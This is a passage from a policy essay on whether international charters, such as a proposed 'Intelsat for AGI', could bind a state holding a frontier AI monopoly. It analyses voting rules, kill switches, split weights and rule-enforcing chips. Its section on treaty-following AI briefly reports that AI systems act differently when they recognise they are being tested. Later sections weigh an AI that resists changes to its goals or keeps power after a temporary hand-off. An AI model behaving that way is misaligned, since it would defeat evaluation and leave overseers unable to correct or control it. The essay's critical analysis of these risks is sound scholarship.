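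Keohane explained the value of reputation with an example from the economist George Akerlof. Used-car buyers often cannot tell good cars from bad ones, so they offer a low price for every car, and owners of good cars refuse to sell. An established dealer can solve this problem because buyers know the dealer wants to keep selling cars in the same town. Similarly, states with a good reputation find it easier to make agreements. But a dealer about to own every car in town would have much less reason to be honest, and so would a monopolist that expected to need no more agreements.

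Rules can also help states act together. Keohane and Martin point out that several possible agreements would often benefit everyone, and that states may fail to reach any of them because they disagree about which is best. A written rule gives them an obvious one to settle on. It also gives outsiders a shared definition of a breach, so they don't spend the first months of a crisis arguing about whether one has occurred. A charter could help a coalition against the monopolist form faster, though it wouldn't make the coalition stronger.

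All these mechanisms discourage cheating while other states can still punish it. Institutionalists do not claim otherwise. Keohane and Martin write that institutions matter "in conjunction with power realities", and that their effects vary with the distribution of power. They were defending rules among states that could hurt one another, so their argument gives good reason to expect a charter to work at first, but much less reason to expect the monopolist to obey the charter once it has a decisive strategic advantage.

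A monopolist could still use these mechanisms against weaker states by inspecting them, cutting off their trade and remembering which of them had cheated. As its lead grew, the charter might therefore remain binding on everyone except the monopolist.

### Why a dominant state might bind itself

Keohane wanted to know whether the cooperation that the United States had organized after 1945 could continue as American dominance faded. In *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2000) studied the opposite situation, in which a great war has just left one state much stronger than the others. That state can dominate the others, withdraw from their affairs, or try to turn its temporary lead into a lasting order that they accept.

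Ikenberry argues that the third choice is often the best for the strong state, even though it must accept some limits on its power. In exchange, weaker states agree to rules that suit it, so it doesn't have to coerce them in every dispute. The rules may also continue to protect its interests after its lead has shrunk. Weaker states gain some protection against being dominated or abandoned, as well as regular chances to influence the strong state's decisions, which Ikenberry calls "voice opportunities". Like a constitution, such an order limits "the returns to power". A party that loses an election under a constitution can accept the result because the winner cannot use one victory to rule for ever.

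Between 1944 and 1951, at the height of its power, the United States led the creation of the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and its main alliances. Ruggie (1995), replying to Mearsheimer, emphasized that American officials had institutional aims of their own and pursued them against realist opposition at home. Ikenberry acknowledges, however, that the United States tried to lock other countries in while leaving itself "as unencumbered as possible".

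He expects such bargains to be more believable among democracies, because outsiders can see how a democracy makes its decisions and can lobby the people who make them. After Napoleon's defeat in 1815, the European powers discussed a general security guarantee, but it failed mainly because the states could not make binding commitments. Russia's foreign policy, for example, depended heavily on Tsar Alexander's personal enthusiasms. A democratic monopolist would have an advantage in making believable commitments, provided that its control of frontier AI did not weaken its democracy.

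The end of the Cold War is the best historical test of whether rules can outlast a shift in power. The United States lost its only serious rival and, by Ikenberry's estimate, led the next strongest state by a wider margin than any leading state had in three centuries. Many realists expected its allies to drift away or combine against it, but neither happened in the following decade. Ikenberry (1998), in *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order*, attributed this to institutions that tied the allies together and to American willingness to exercise restraint. The rules remained in place after the Soviet Union collapsed, although they had begun partly as a response to it.

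That is evidence against the view that a state drops its promises as soon as it can. But the United States still wanted foreign bases, markets and lenders in the 1990s, and Russia still had thousands of nuclear weapons. The rules also didn't always hold, as when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 without the Security Council's approval. The decade after the Cold War shows that rules can survive a large shift in power among states that still need one another, but a decisive strategic advantage would be a harder test.

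Ikenberry also argues that a wider gap in power makes the bargain more attractive to both sides, because the strong state has more to offer and the weak have more to fear. This can be true only up to a point. Other states would want a bargain with an AI monopolist more than ever, but a monopolist that expected to stay ahead permanently would have no use for insurance against decline, and it would gain little by ruling with consent if AI could do most of the policing.

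The bargain would therefore have to be made while the future monopolist still needed foreign chips, engineers and goodwill. Whether it lasted would depend on what Ikenberry calls the stickiness of institutions. Governments write the rules into their own laws, officials build careers on them, and companies make investments that assume the rules will continue, so leaving becomes harder every year. The postwar institutions had more than forty years to become established before the Soviet Union collapsed. A charter might also have decades if AI progress were slow, but only a few years or less if it led to the intelligence explosion that Forethought's researchers describe.

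### Who gains more

Mearsheimer's second objection would apply even if the monopolist never broke a rule. Like Waltz, he argues that states care about relative gains, or how much they gain compared with others, because a country that grows richer than its rivals can turn the difference into military power. So a charter that made every country wealthier could still leave most of them less secure if some gained more than others.

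This worry can arise even among friendly states. Mearsheimer cites studies of Cold War negotiations among rich democracies over communications and trade barriers. The governments seemed to worry much more about who would gain most than about cheating. Keohane later admitted that he had paid too little attention to the problem.

Keohane and Martin reply that relative gains matter much more in some situations than in others. They cite Duncan Snidal, who showed that worries about relative gains should rarely prevent cooperation when the total gains are large or when more than two states are involved. When there are many states, a country that falls behind one of them can form a coalition with others. Robert Powell argued in 1991 that states care less about relative gains when war would do so much damage that nobody seriously considers it.

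Snidal's argument would apply poorly to a frontier AI monopoly. He allowed for an exception where there are only two states or where some are much stronger than others, and a monopolist would be much stronger than any coalition of the rest. Whether Powell's condition holds would depend on the country. A state without a secure nuclear deterrent would have good reason to worry about the monopolist's growing wealth, though a state with one could worry less. Mearsheimer adds that nuclear weapons did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from competing intensely for forty years.

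The objection is less persuasive for a middle power than for a great power. Japan would fall behind the monopolist whether or not it signed, so the size of the gap would be of little help to its leaders in deciding. They might care more about whether South Korea received better terms. Keohane and Martin argue that institutions can help with that sort of rivalry by showing each member what the others are getting and adjusting the shares over time.

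### Who can pass and block decisions in "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty for a project called Intelsat for AGI. The nine founding members would be the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries that supply essential parts of the chip industry (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Taiwan would not be a founder despite its chip factories, because its absence might make China more willing to join later. Other countries, and companies worth more than $1 trillion, could become members by buying equity and accepting the rules. All members would need the project's approval to train an AI system using more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations.

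The core idea of Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) is to give other countries real influence over a few decisions and let the United States run the project day to day. Votes depend on equity, of which the United States would hold 52 percent and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would be reserved for countries in good standing, which must refrain from unauthorized frontier training and from attacking members. The remaining 23 percent would be for sale.

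Most decisions need a simple majority. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes, and the proposal also requires two thirds of the founders (six of the nine) to agree. If countries bought all the equity on sale and everyone voted, the results would be as follows.

| Group | Share of votes | Ordinary decisions | Major decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 52% | Can pass | Can block but not pass |
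| All nine founders | 67% | Can pass | Can pass |
| The eight other founders | 15% | Cannot block | Can block only through the founders' condition |
| All non-founders | 33% | Cannot block | Cannot block |
| Everyone except the United States | 48% | Cannot block | Can block but not pass |

The founders' 67 percent is just above the two-thirds threshold for major decisions, so China and the other non-founders could never block a decision on which the founders agreed, even if they bought every available share. China would be asked to stop its own frontier work in return for a minority holding with no veto. A great power with a good chance of building frontier AI itself would be unlikely to accept those terms.

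The other founders would be in a much better position, because decisions would need the agreement of six founders and any four could withhold it. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could together block a decision to deploy a new model or change the values it follows. But the draft treaty at the end of the proposal leaves out that condition and requires only two thirds of the vote. Under that text, these eight founders would need the support of other countries to block a decision.

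The draft also lets companies own equity but not vote, and it does not define whether the two thirds refers to all equity or only voting equity. If only voting equity counts, each share a company buys increases the American percentage of the total. If companies bought all 23 percent on sale, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 percent. It would reach two thirds, and could pass major decisions alone, once companies held 22 points.

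The United States might also hold two thirds of the votes on the first day, because the project would sell the 23 percent in stages and unsold equity has no owner to vote with it. Unless the eventual buyers' votes counted from the start, the United States would begin with 67.5 percent. Major decisions include amendments to the treaty, so it could immediately rewrite the rules. The governing board might concentrate votes further, because only countries with more than 1 percent of the investment would have seats. If the countries sharing the reserved 10 percent had no seats and therefore no votes, the United States would reach two thirds once companies owned 12 points.

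Better drafting could fix this. If a major decision needed two thirds of all equity, the United States could never pass one alone. When companies owned the full 23 percent, other countries would need only a little over 10 percentage points to block a decision, and the eight founders could do so alone. Restoring the founders' condition to the treaty would also work. The gap is probably an oversight, since Forethought's note is tentative and its author expects many of the specifics to be wrong, but it shows how easily a limit on the monopolist can be lost between a summary and a legal text.

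Changing the denominator would not solve the problem of enforcement, which the draft also classes as a major decision. With 52 percent, the United States could block any measure to enforce the treaty against itself. Baruch had wanted to rule out this kind of veto in 1946. Forethought's researchers also propose kill switches and split model weights in case the United States tries to take over the project.

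The list of major decisions has another gap. It covers which laboratory does the work, when to deploy or publish a model, and what constraints to place on its values, including one against loyalty to any single country or person, but it does not specifically cover how fast to use AI for research inside the project. A powerful system could help build a still more powerful one before anybody proposed to deploy either. The draft does require two thirds of the vote for a policy on how to scale up AI safely, and other members could use that vote to demand limits on internal research, though they would need to do so early.

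### The promises to countries outside

Countries that stayed out of the project but remained in good standing would get cheap but restricted access to its models and the right to trade in products made with AI. They would also get part of the profits and a fair share of any resources that AI made newly valuable. The project would promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries not in good standing would get none of this and would lose all AI-related trade.

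These benefits are a form of issue linkage, and they give outsiders a strong reason to obey, but the project has weaker reasons to do so. It would decide by a two-thirds vote which countries were in good standing, so the nine founders could withdraw the benefits without asking anyone else. An outsider that thought the project had violated its sovereignty could not impose a comparable penalty.

The profit shares also raise the worry about relative gains again. The United States now produces about a quarter of the world's income, but it would receive 52 percent of the project's profits. Countries would split half of the reserved 10 percent equally and the other half by population. If every country qualified, Indonesia would receive about 0.2 percent of all profits, although it produces a little over 1 percent of the world's income today. Indonesia might still become far richer, particularly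 if AI also raised wages and lowered prices there. But if the project's profits came to make up most of the world's income, then even if everyone kept their promises, Indonesia would have a much smaller share of the world economy and the United States a much larger one.

### The original Intelsat

Intelsat, the satellite consortium that inspired the proposal, is one of the institutionalists' better examples. Hadshar (2025), in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, describes how the United States brought its allies into a global communications system that it had the technology and money to build alone. The United States wanted a quick victory over the Soviet Union in the space race and influence in developing countries, and imposing a system on those countries would have undermined that influence. It also needed other governments to allow ground stations on their soil and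 to help reserve radio frequencies through an international body where each country had one vote.

The interim agreements of 1964 based votes on expected use of the system. The United States started with 60.1 percent and could never fall below 50.5. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percentage points. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5, so the United States needed some European support. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 points if the members had not agreed within 60 days, so Europe could delay them but not stop them.

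Intelsat for AGI would require about as much outside support as Intelsat did in 1964. If countries owned all the equity, the United States would need about 15 of the 48 points held by others to pass a major decision, or 31 percent. In 1964 it needed 12.5 of about 40, also 31 percent. In practice, Intelsat's members made most of their decisions unanimously, which suggests that the Americans listened to their partners even when they could have outvoted them.

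The interim agreements also committed the United States to call negotiations on permanent terms, and it did so in 1969. The new agreements took effect in 1973 and capped the American share of the vote at 40 percent, however much the country used the system. They also transferred management from COMSAT, an American company, to Intelsat itself by 1979. A dominant state kept its promise to renegotiate and accepted terms that ended its majority, though no one forced it to.

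But everyone involved had expected the American lead to shrink. American negotiators agreed to lose control later in exchange for having it at the beginning, and tried to make the interim period last as long as possible. Early control mattered more to them because they wanted to choose the type of satellite. They got the high-orbit satellites they preferred, which could serve poor countries more cheaply, and the later loss of votes did not undo that choice. Hadshar acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to make such a trade over AI if its dominance is growing.

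The same trade would also be worse for the other members. Intelsat's other members gave up influence in the 1960s and received more in the 1970s, when it was still useful. In an AGI project, early decisions could determine who holds power afterwards, and the United States would have the most control over those decisions. The draft treaty calls for permanent arrangements within five years of the development of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. Five years after AGI, the other members might have nothing left to bargain with. The draft has no rule for what happens if the talks fail, and it lets an expert committee decide when AGI has arrived without specifying who would appoint the committee's members.

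Other countries have more leverage today than in the 1960s, when European governments considered threatening to build a rival satellite system but realized they lacked the technology. American AI companies now depend on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. Forethought's researchers suggest that a small group of democracies should form a coalition before approaching Washington, much as the Europeans negotiated as a bloc over Intelsat. The coalition could ask for permanent terms to take effect before AGI exists, or for a larger share of the votes on how to build it.

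Another proposal in Forethought's series would start the talks when AI crossed agreed capability thresholds, rather than on a set date. The United States would then pause frontier development for a month and invite other countries to draft treaties. Bargaining would happen earlier, while other governments might still have something to withhold. But a month would be very short. The Intelsat negotiators, who were dividing up a telephone and television network, took more than two years to agree on a text.

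## Technical and legal devices for binding a monopolist

Even a carefully drafted charter depends on the monopolist's willingness to obey it. Several recent proposals would reduce that dependence by building the charter's limits into data centers, chips, weapons or the AI systems themselves. If even one such device worked reliably, it would refute the claim that the charter cannot bind the monopolist.

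Some devices make the monopolist lose something valuable if it breaks its word, which deters it only if the loss exceeds the gain from cheating. Others, which Patell and Guest call foreclosure guarantees, would remove the means of cheating. A real foreclosure guarantee would hold however large the gain. But a monopolist can often build a second system without the guarantee, in which case the guarantee only delays a breach.

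### Kill switches, chips held abroad and automatic penalties

Under Forethought's plan for Intelsat for AGI, half of the project's data centers would be in the United States and the rest in other founders. The leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to kill switches. If the United States took full control of the data centers after the project had built AGI, another founder could shut them down before the United States made much use of them.

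The United States could jam the shutdown command or disconnect the switches before the founders could use them. Engineers could defeat jamming by designing the chips to stop unless they receive a new permit every few weeks. A copied model is a worse problem, because it could run in a data center that the founders don't know about and so can't switch off. The founders could test the switches at known sites without warning, but they would also have to search for hidden ones.

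The governments would also have to decide how many of them must agree before a switch works. If one government can act alone, it can threaten to halt the whole project over an unrelated quarrel. If several must agree, the United States has time to pressure or reward the governments whose support it needs.

Countries that supply the United States could ask for a similar power without joining any project. In *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion*, Davidson suggests a deal in which allies keep supplying advanced chips, the United States keeps giving them access to frontier AI, and the allies can destroy American data centers if that access stops. He also mentions putting the data centers somewhere easy to attack, such as space. The deal would give Japan or the Netherlands leverage, but Washington would have to leave some of its most valuable property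 open to foreign attack.

Patell and Guest also suggest using AI chips as the deposit in escrow, because the chips would never have to be returned. If a deposit were returned on a fixed date, the monopolist could behave well until then and break the charter afterward. The United States would house a large number of chips in a country where it has little control and use them over the internet. If the United States broke the charter, the host could seize or destroy them. American forces might try to recover the chips, but they would have to attack the host and the victim at the same time, which is harder than attacking the victim alone.

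The earlier example, in which a monopolist and an outsider share a value of 1 a year, shows roughly how large the loss would have to be. The monopolist got 0.6 a year by keeping the charter and 0.95 by cheating an outsider that could not retaliate. The extra 0.35 a year is worth 3.5 in total. If the monopolist lost half its chips for cheating, and therefore half its income, or 0.475 a year, the loss would have to last about 13 years to cancel the gain. Even if it lost its entire income, it would still be better off for having cheated if it recovered within four years. Companies can already replace chips faster than that, and a monopolist with automated factories might need only months.

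Kill switches and escrow can therefore deter a breach when the gain is modest or rebuilding is slow. These conditions are more likely early in a monopoly than late. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows. They also suggest depositing things that AI cannot make more abundant, such as historical artifacts, but few governments would give up world dominance to recover them.

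All these penalties depend on a foreign government being brave enough to impose them. Patell and Guest's most speculative device, automatic degradation, would take effect without a government's decision. If sensors detected that the United States had launched a first strike, a surprise attack designed to prevent or limit retaliation, a mechanism would cut the power to its military data centers or lock its weapons. A rival could try to trigger the mechanism with forged evidence, and a harsher penalty would give the rival more to gain by doing so. An override would protect against false alarms, but the monopolist could try to capture it.

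The closest legal precedent is the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If one party complained, United Nations sanctions would return after a set period unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025 and the sanctions returned, but Russia and China refused to recognize them. The penalty was legally automatic, but governments still had to enforce it. A mechanism wired into a data center's power supply would avoid that problem, as long as the monopolist did not build new data centers without it.

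### War powers and covert action

Ordinary legislation could also discourage a breach. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, an American president who uses force without prior approval must report to Congress within 48 hours and stop within 60 days unless Congress agrees. Presidents have read these limits narrowly. Government lawyers argued that the air strikes on Libya in 2011 were not "hostilities" and that those on Syria in 2018 were not war in the constitutional sense. The Trump administration took a similar view of its 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear program.

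An attack with AI-designed weapons could be over long before the sixtieth day. A 2014 reform bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts, or is expected to last, more than a week. Patell and Guest point out that even this bill might not cover a quick attack by machines, which might meet neither condition.

The rules on covert action have larger gaps. The president normally has to inform the congressional intelligence committees before an operation begins, but can limit the notice to eight senior members or give it afterwards "in a timely fashion". Congress and the White House interpret that phrase differently, and Patell and Guest suggest replacing it with a deadline. The Pentagon can also give its most secret programs "waived" status, which confines information about them to a handful of legislators. Patell and Guest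 would stop it from doing this for weapons developed with AI.

Foreign governments can read such a law, but they cannot check whether officials secretly break it. Its main value is that, to break it, a president would have to deceive or defy Congress as well as a foreign rival. Congress could later repeal the law, and voters might forgive a president who broke it and won. Rivals might also infer from new rules for AI-designed weapons that such weapons were on the way. If the monopolist were an international body, it would have no congress, so its founders would have to write equivalent limits into its charter.

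### Split weights and chips that enforce rules

Forethought's plan would also, if technically feasible, encrypt the project's model weights and give each of the nine founders part of the key, so that nobody could use a model unless six of them agreed. Adi Shamir published a method for sharing a secret this way in 1979. The key would be a secret number, and the project would choose a random polynomial of degree five whose value at zero is that number. Each founder would get a different point elsewhere on the curve. Any six points determine the curve and so reveal the key. Five points fit every possible key equally well, so five founders working together would learn nothing about it.

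Any four founders could therefore keep a model locked, whatever their share of the votes. Six other founders could also unlock a model without the United States, which Washington might not accept.

The mathematics of splitting a model's decryption key among the founders is sound, but chips have to decrypt the model before running it, and whoever controlled the chips at that moment might be able to copy the weights. The project would presumably want to run its best model almost all the time, so the split key would mainly protect models in storage. The United States could also train a replacement, because it would have half the data centers and probably many of the engineers. The other founders could take part in a test to confirm that their own parts of the key were genuine, but they could not confirm that no unlocked copy existed.

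To keep a running model under joint control, the chips themselves would have to enforce the rules. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a sealed, tamper-resistant enclosure that holds an AI chip together with a second processor that supervises it. In its strictest form the system would work as follows:

1. A group of states agrees on rules, for example that nobody may train a model above a certain size unless it passes safety tests.
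2. Each state signs the rules cryptographically. The second processor accepts only rules that carry every signature.
3. The processor blocks any computation that breaks the rules.
4. The rules expire after, say, three months. The chips then lock unless the states have all signed a new version or a majority has extended the old one.

In a milder form, the processor only produces trustworthy reports of what the chip has done, and governments decide how to respond.

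Aarne and Petrie distinguish two guarantees that such chips might support. A balance-of-power guarantee stops any state from getting too far ahead, for example by capping the size of training runs, requiring the leader to share its models, or letting each bloc disable the others' chips. A sovereignty guarantee lets the leader pull ahead but stops it from threatening anyone, for example by forbidding research that would undermine other states' nuclear deterrents.

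A leading state would much prefer to give a sovereignty guarantee, because it could keep its lead. Aarne and Petrie think lagging states may prefer to demand a balance of power while they still have the strength to bargain. Nobody can list the inventions that might defeat a nuclear deterrent in twenty years, and by the time they appeared, the lagging states would be too far behind to demand new terms. Verifying a ban on such inventions could mean monitoring a country's entire research system. A frontier AI charter can offer only a sovereignty guarantee, the weaker promise, unless the monopolist shares what it builds, because a balance of power in AI is close to the opposite of a monopoly.

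Both guarantees depend on chips that haven't been tampered with. Aarne and Petrie would station foreign inspectors in the factories and examine perhaps one finished device in a thousand. If a government slipped 1,000 tampered chips into production, the inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of sampling at least one. With 3,000, the chance rises to 95 percent. But a single tampered chip might be enough to smuggle a model out, and inspectors would miss it 999 times in 1,000. So sampling is a good defense against a large secret data center but offers almost no protection against model theft.

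Another safeguard is to put two supervising processors in each device, one made by each of two rival blocs, and lock the chip if their outputs differ. Countries in neither bloc could then trust the device as long as they believed the blocs were not colluding. But under a monopoly, there might be no rival bloc able to make its own processor.

The worst failure would be for one state to secretly learn to evade an agreement's rules and then refuse to sign the correction, leaving it the only state not bound by the rules. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement based on reporting would probably be more stable than one based on enforced rules, because if one side cheats, the other can immediately stop complying too.

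They support this with a simple model of two rivals. Suppose that winning the AI race is worth 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power, and that the first to cheat has a 75 percent chance of winning. They find that even a 10 percent risk of catastrophe could keep both sides in the agreement. If losing and catastrophe both count as zero, cheating is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, against 1 for staying, which is roughly break-even. For a monopolist that was certain to win, cheating would be worth 1.35, and the risk of catastrophe would have to exceed one in three to deter it. Breaking a promise to helpless states might not even restart a race, in which case the monopolist would face little risk to deter it.

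### Defensive weapons and treaty-following AI

The engineer Eric Drexler used the term "active shields" in the 1980s for weapons that can only defend. Such a weapon would stay locked until its sensors detected an enemy attack. Patell and Guest set demanding conditions for it. Other states must be able to confirm that the lock is real, that nobody can remove it, and that the monopolist is not building unlocked replacements. Locked weapons must also make up most of the monopolist's arsenal. Nobody must be able to fool the sensors, although the monopolist could gain by faking an attack on itself, and its enemies could gain by hiding a real one.

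A geographic lock is simpler, since the weapon only has to detect its location. Patell and Guest give the example of a Minuteman III nuclear missile that disables itself on entering an adversary's airspace. That missile could not be used to start a war or to retaliate, so a government would be unlikely to lock its whole nuclear force this way.

Defensive weapons can also make an attack safer for the side that has them. A perfect missile shield would take away other countries' second-strike capability without an attack, and the monopolist could then threaten them with whatever unlocked weapons it had kept. Aarne and Petrie list advanced missile defense among the technologies that a sovereignty guarantee might have to forbid. Because Japan has no deterrent to lose, a guarantee that allowed active shields would reassure it more than it would reassure Russia.

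If AI systems will do much of a monopolist's military and diplomatic work, another way to bind the monopolist is to make those systems keep its promises. A model specification is a document in which a developer sets out how an AI system should behave. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications of American systems, with a public procedure for any change. The United States has already promised such respect in the United Nations Charter. Even a weak version, in which officials could quietly remove the clause, would make a breach slightly riskier because they would still run some risk of exposure.

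Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, develop this into a full proposal for AI agents that obey their government except where an order would break a particular treaty. They adapt law-following AI, a similar idea for domestic law that LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) traces to Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues. Before acting, an agent would look for treaty provisions that its goal or plan might violate. It would interpret them, consulting an arbitration body's rulings if the text was unclear, and estimate the chance that the action would breach the treaty. If that chance exceeded a limit the states had agreed on, the agent would refuse.

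Human officials sometimes refuse illegal orders or tell a newspaper about them, and they may fear prosecution or foreign sanctions. An AI agent loyal only to its government would lack these restraints, and Maas and Olasunkanmi compare such agents to henchmen. A monopolist that replaced its officials with them would lose an important internal check on betrayal. Treaty-following AI could restore that check, reduce the need for intrusive inspections, and make a promise to share the benefits of AI much harder to withdraw.

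An AI agent's legal skill is probably less of an obstacle than the difficulty of knowing whether its stated reasoning produced its decision. AI-written briefs received average to superior scores in the 2025 Jessup competition, a leading contest for students of international law. However, the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that language models could correctly describe how to identify customary international law but had not used that method to reach their own answers. AI systems have also behaved well when they recognized they were being tested and differently at other times.

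Even if the system were perfectly obedient, foreign governments would need to verify that the system in use is the one they tested, because anyone with the weights can cheaply retrain a model to drop its refusals. They would also need to verify that no other powerful system exists, which could require tracking large amounts of computing power across the whole country. Without this second check, the government being checked could send a forbidden task to agents in a department that the treaty did not cover.

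A treaty-following system would still leave two gaps. It might design a sensor for ocean research that the navy then used, without any AI, to find submarines. It might also help build a successor that did not follow the treaty. To close the second gap, Patell and Guest suggest a system that refuses to work on any successor that lacks the same restriction. They warn that such a system would be extremely difficult to build and would suppress people's ability to change an AI system's goals, which many safety researchers consider essential for preventing accidents.

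### A superintelligence that refuses to crush middle powers

In 2026, Forethought published Davidson's two-stage plan for middle powers. They would first keep as much economic and military leverage as possible while AI improves. If the United States still moved towards total dominance, they would demand that it design its superintelligence to refuse to help crush them. The United States could grow as rich as it liked, but it could never attack these countries or interfere with their sovereignty. In the edited version of the post, Davidson adds that the United States could also bind itself to keep sharing frontier AI with them.

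The attraction is that AI might enforce a promise that no court could. A court needs police or an army to carry out its judgment, and no army could defeat the monopolist. But if superintelligence ran the monopolist's own army and intelligence services, a government that wanted to break the charter would have nobody to carry out the order. Hobbes argued that covenants need force behind them, and here the covenant would be built into the force itself. The promise would also survive a change of government, which most of the signals that Patell and Guest examined do not.

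Davidson's optimistic case is that the United States would give up little, because it could still meet its security needs and conquering its allies is not an important American goal. In return, other countries would cooperate with it economically, leave its data centers alone and not threaten nuclear war. A restrained government might well find this a good bargain.

Davidson also makes a strong case against his own idea. The promise would be truly binding only if the United States could not break it by retraining the system, switching it off, replacing it with a stronger one, passing new laws or sending the armed forces to destroy the data centers. The country would have to hand over military and political power to AI permanently, which he calls "an insane degree of irrevocable hand-off".

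Verification would be correspondingly hard. Inspectors who watched the whole training process might learn that the system was disposed to refuse, but they would still need to know whether the American government, with help from other AI systems, could overpower it. Davidson compares this to predicting "who would win this civil war". People are poor at predicting ordinary civil wars, even when they can count the soldiers. In this one, the outcome might depend on a hidden software flaw or a secret data center, and both sides would have reason to conceal their strength.

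Either answer to the inspectors' question would be a problem. If the government would win, the promise does not bind it. If the AI would win, Americans would live under a power they could not remove. The United States would then face the self-help argument itself, because its survival would depend on the good behavior of a system that nobody could control. Realists who advise Canada not to trust the monopolist would have to give the United States the same advice about the AI.

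Mistakes in the design would be permanent too. One commenter on Davidson's post could not see how the hand-off could happen early enough to reassure middle powers but late enough not to be reckless. This is a serious difficulty because Davidson himself argues that middle powers lose bargaining power as they wait. He expects a realistic hand-off to be gradual, with no clear moment when people lose the ability to take back control. That might frighten Americans less, but other countries would not know when they had become safe.

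To make the hand-off less drastic, Davidson suggests a time limit. The system's refusal to help crush middle powers might last only for the next two years, which could cover a period in which AI improved very quickly through better software alone. Afterwards, he argues, progress would depend more on physical chips, and the countries that supply them would have more leverage. The limit helps only if the United States still needs foreign suppliers when it expires. If American companies had by then learned from superintelligence how to make everything at home, middle powers would have nothing left to bargain with when the protection ended. The same commenter suggested that a temporary hand-off might require as much trust as a permanent one, since an AI with that much power could choose to keep it.

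Someone would also have to define "crush". If the system only refused to help with invasions, the United States could still cut off a country's access to AI and trade until it gave in, and that country would not have survived in Mearsheimer's broad sense. If the system refused to help with any form of pressure, it would have to judge ordinary trade disputes, and no government could appeal its decisions.

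Making a rule unbreakable also prevents anyone from correcting it. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that AGI could make it possible to preserve detailed goals without drift and to run institutions that pursued them for millions of years. Digital copies with error correction would keep the goals intact, and a dominant institution would have no rival to overthrow it. A system built this way to protect state sovereignty might protect today's borders and dictatorships as well as its democracies. It could refuse to help stop a genocide because doing so would interfere in another country's affairs.

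An amendment procedure would reduce this danger, but the monopolist might gain control of it. If the United States could pass amendments alone, as it could under some readings of Forethought's draft treaty, the AI would enforce whatever Washington wrote. Giving every middle power a veto would guard against this, but a bad rule might then last as long as one of them benefited from it.

### Partial reassurance, mostly for members

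Much depends on who can operate a device. Most of the designs give that power to the states inside the arrangement.

| Device | Who could use or maintain it | What a country outside would get |
|---|---|---|
| Kill switches | Founders, or allies with a special deal | Help only if one of them acted for it |
| Chips held abroad | The host country | Help only if the host acted for it |
| Automatic penalties | Nobody, once built | Protection if an attack on it counted as a trigger |
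| War-powers law | The monopolist's legislature | Some protection from a hasty attack |
| Split weights | Any four founders, by withholding their parts | No say in how the project used a model |
| Rule-enforcing chips | The states that sign the rules | Protection only if the rules covered it |
| Defensive weapons | Nobody, once built | Protection from those weapons |
| Treaty-following AI | The parties to the treaty, by amending it | Whatever the treaty promised it |

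If the United States used the project's AI to coerce Indonesia, Canada could shut down the data centers, but it would lose its own access to AI and anger its most important ally for the sake of a country it owed little. Indonesia would have only the project's promise to respect its sovereignty, with no switch or key to enforce it. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could hold, as a bloc, one of the signatures needed to change the rules on AI chips. That would let them veto new rules but not punish breaches of existing ones.

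Patell and Guest conclude that it is very hard to give rivals certainty. Only a combination of major policy changes and technical breakthroughs might reassure rivals who are sure of the worst. For rivals who are unsure, several imperfect measures together may be enough. Some of these are easy to adopt, such as holding regular talks and appointing officials with a record of restraint.

The devices can be much less reliable if a state is unsure whether the monopolist would trample it. The state in the earlier example would tolerate a 10 percent chance of being trampled. If it were sure it would be trampled without the devices, they would have to work 90 percent of the time to keep it from attacking first. If it put the risk at 12.5 percent, they would have to work only 20 percent of the time.

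Closing a frontier AI program is a larger step than refraining from a war. The great power in the earlier example needed to be about 85 percent sure that the charter would hold. If it thought the monopolist would otherwise have an even chance of cheating, it could sign only if the devices prevented at least 70 percent of betrayals. The middle power needed to be only 38 percent sure, so it could sign at those odds without any devices, although it would have the most to gain from them afterwards.

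## What allied reliance on American protection shows

The fourth step of the self-help argument is that no state may stake its survival on a promise that nobody can enforce. Dozens of states appear to do that. *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm 2023) counts 71 states that the United States was committed to defend through 19 alliances between 1945 and 2003, and no court or army could have made it honor those commitments. Some of these states, including West Germany and South Korea, also gave up efforts to get their own nuclear weapons. If they could trust the United States with their survival for decades, perhaps they could trust a frontier AI monopolist too.

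This evidence makes "no state can" hard to defend as a prediction. The claim might still be good advice if the allies were wrong to trust Washington or were relying on something besides its promises.

### What the treaties say

A security guarantee is a state's promise to defend another if it is attacked. Extended deterrence is the policy of preventing an attack on an ally by threatening to retaliate for it, and the American version includes a threat to use nuclear weapons. The threat has to convince both the adversary and the ally, and the ally is harder to convince. Denis Healey, Britain's defense secretary in the late 1960s, reckoned that a 5 percent chance of American retaliation would deter the Russians, but that it would take a 95 percent chance to reassure the Europeans.

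The treaties commit the United States to less than people often suppose. Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty treats an attack on one member as an attack on all, but it requires each member to take only "such action as it deems necessary". Under its treaties with Japan and South Korea, the United States must act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes, which leaves open how, when and on what scale. Storm notes that the United States joined more than a third of its postwar defense alliances under President Eisenhower, who took particular care to avoid tight commitments.

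Any party can also leave these treaties on a year's notice. The United States did this to Taiwan, whose defense treaty ended in 1980.

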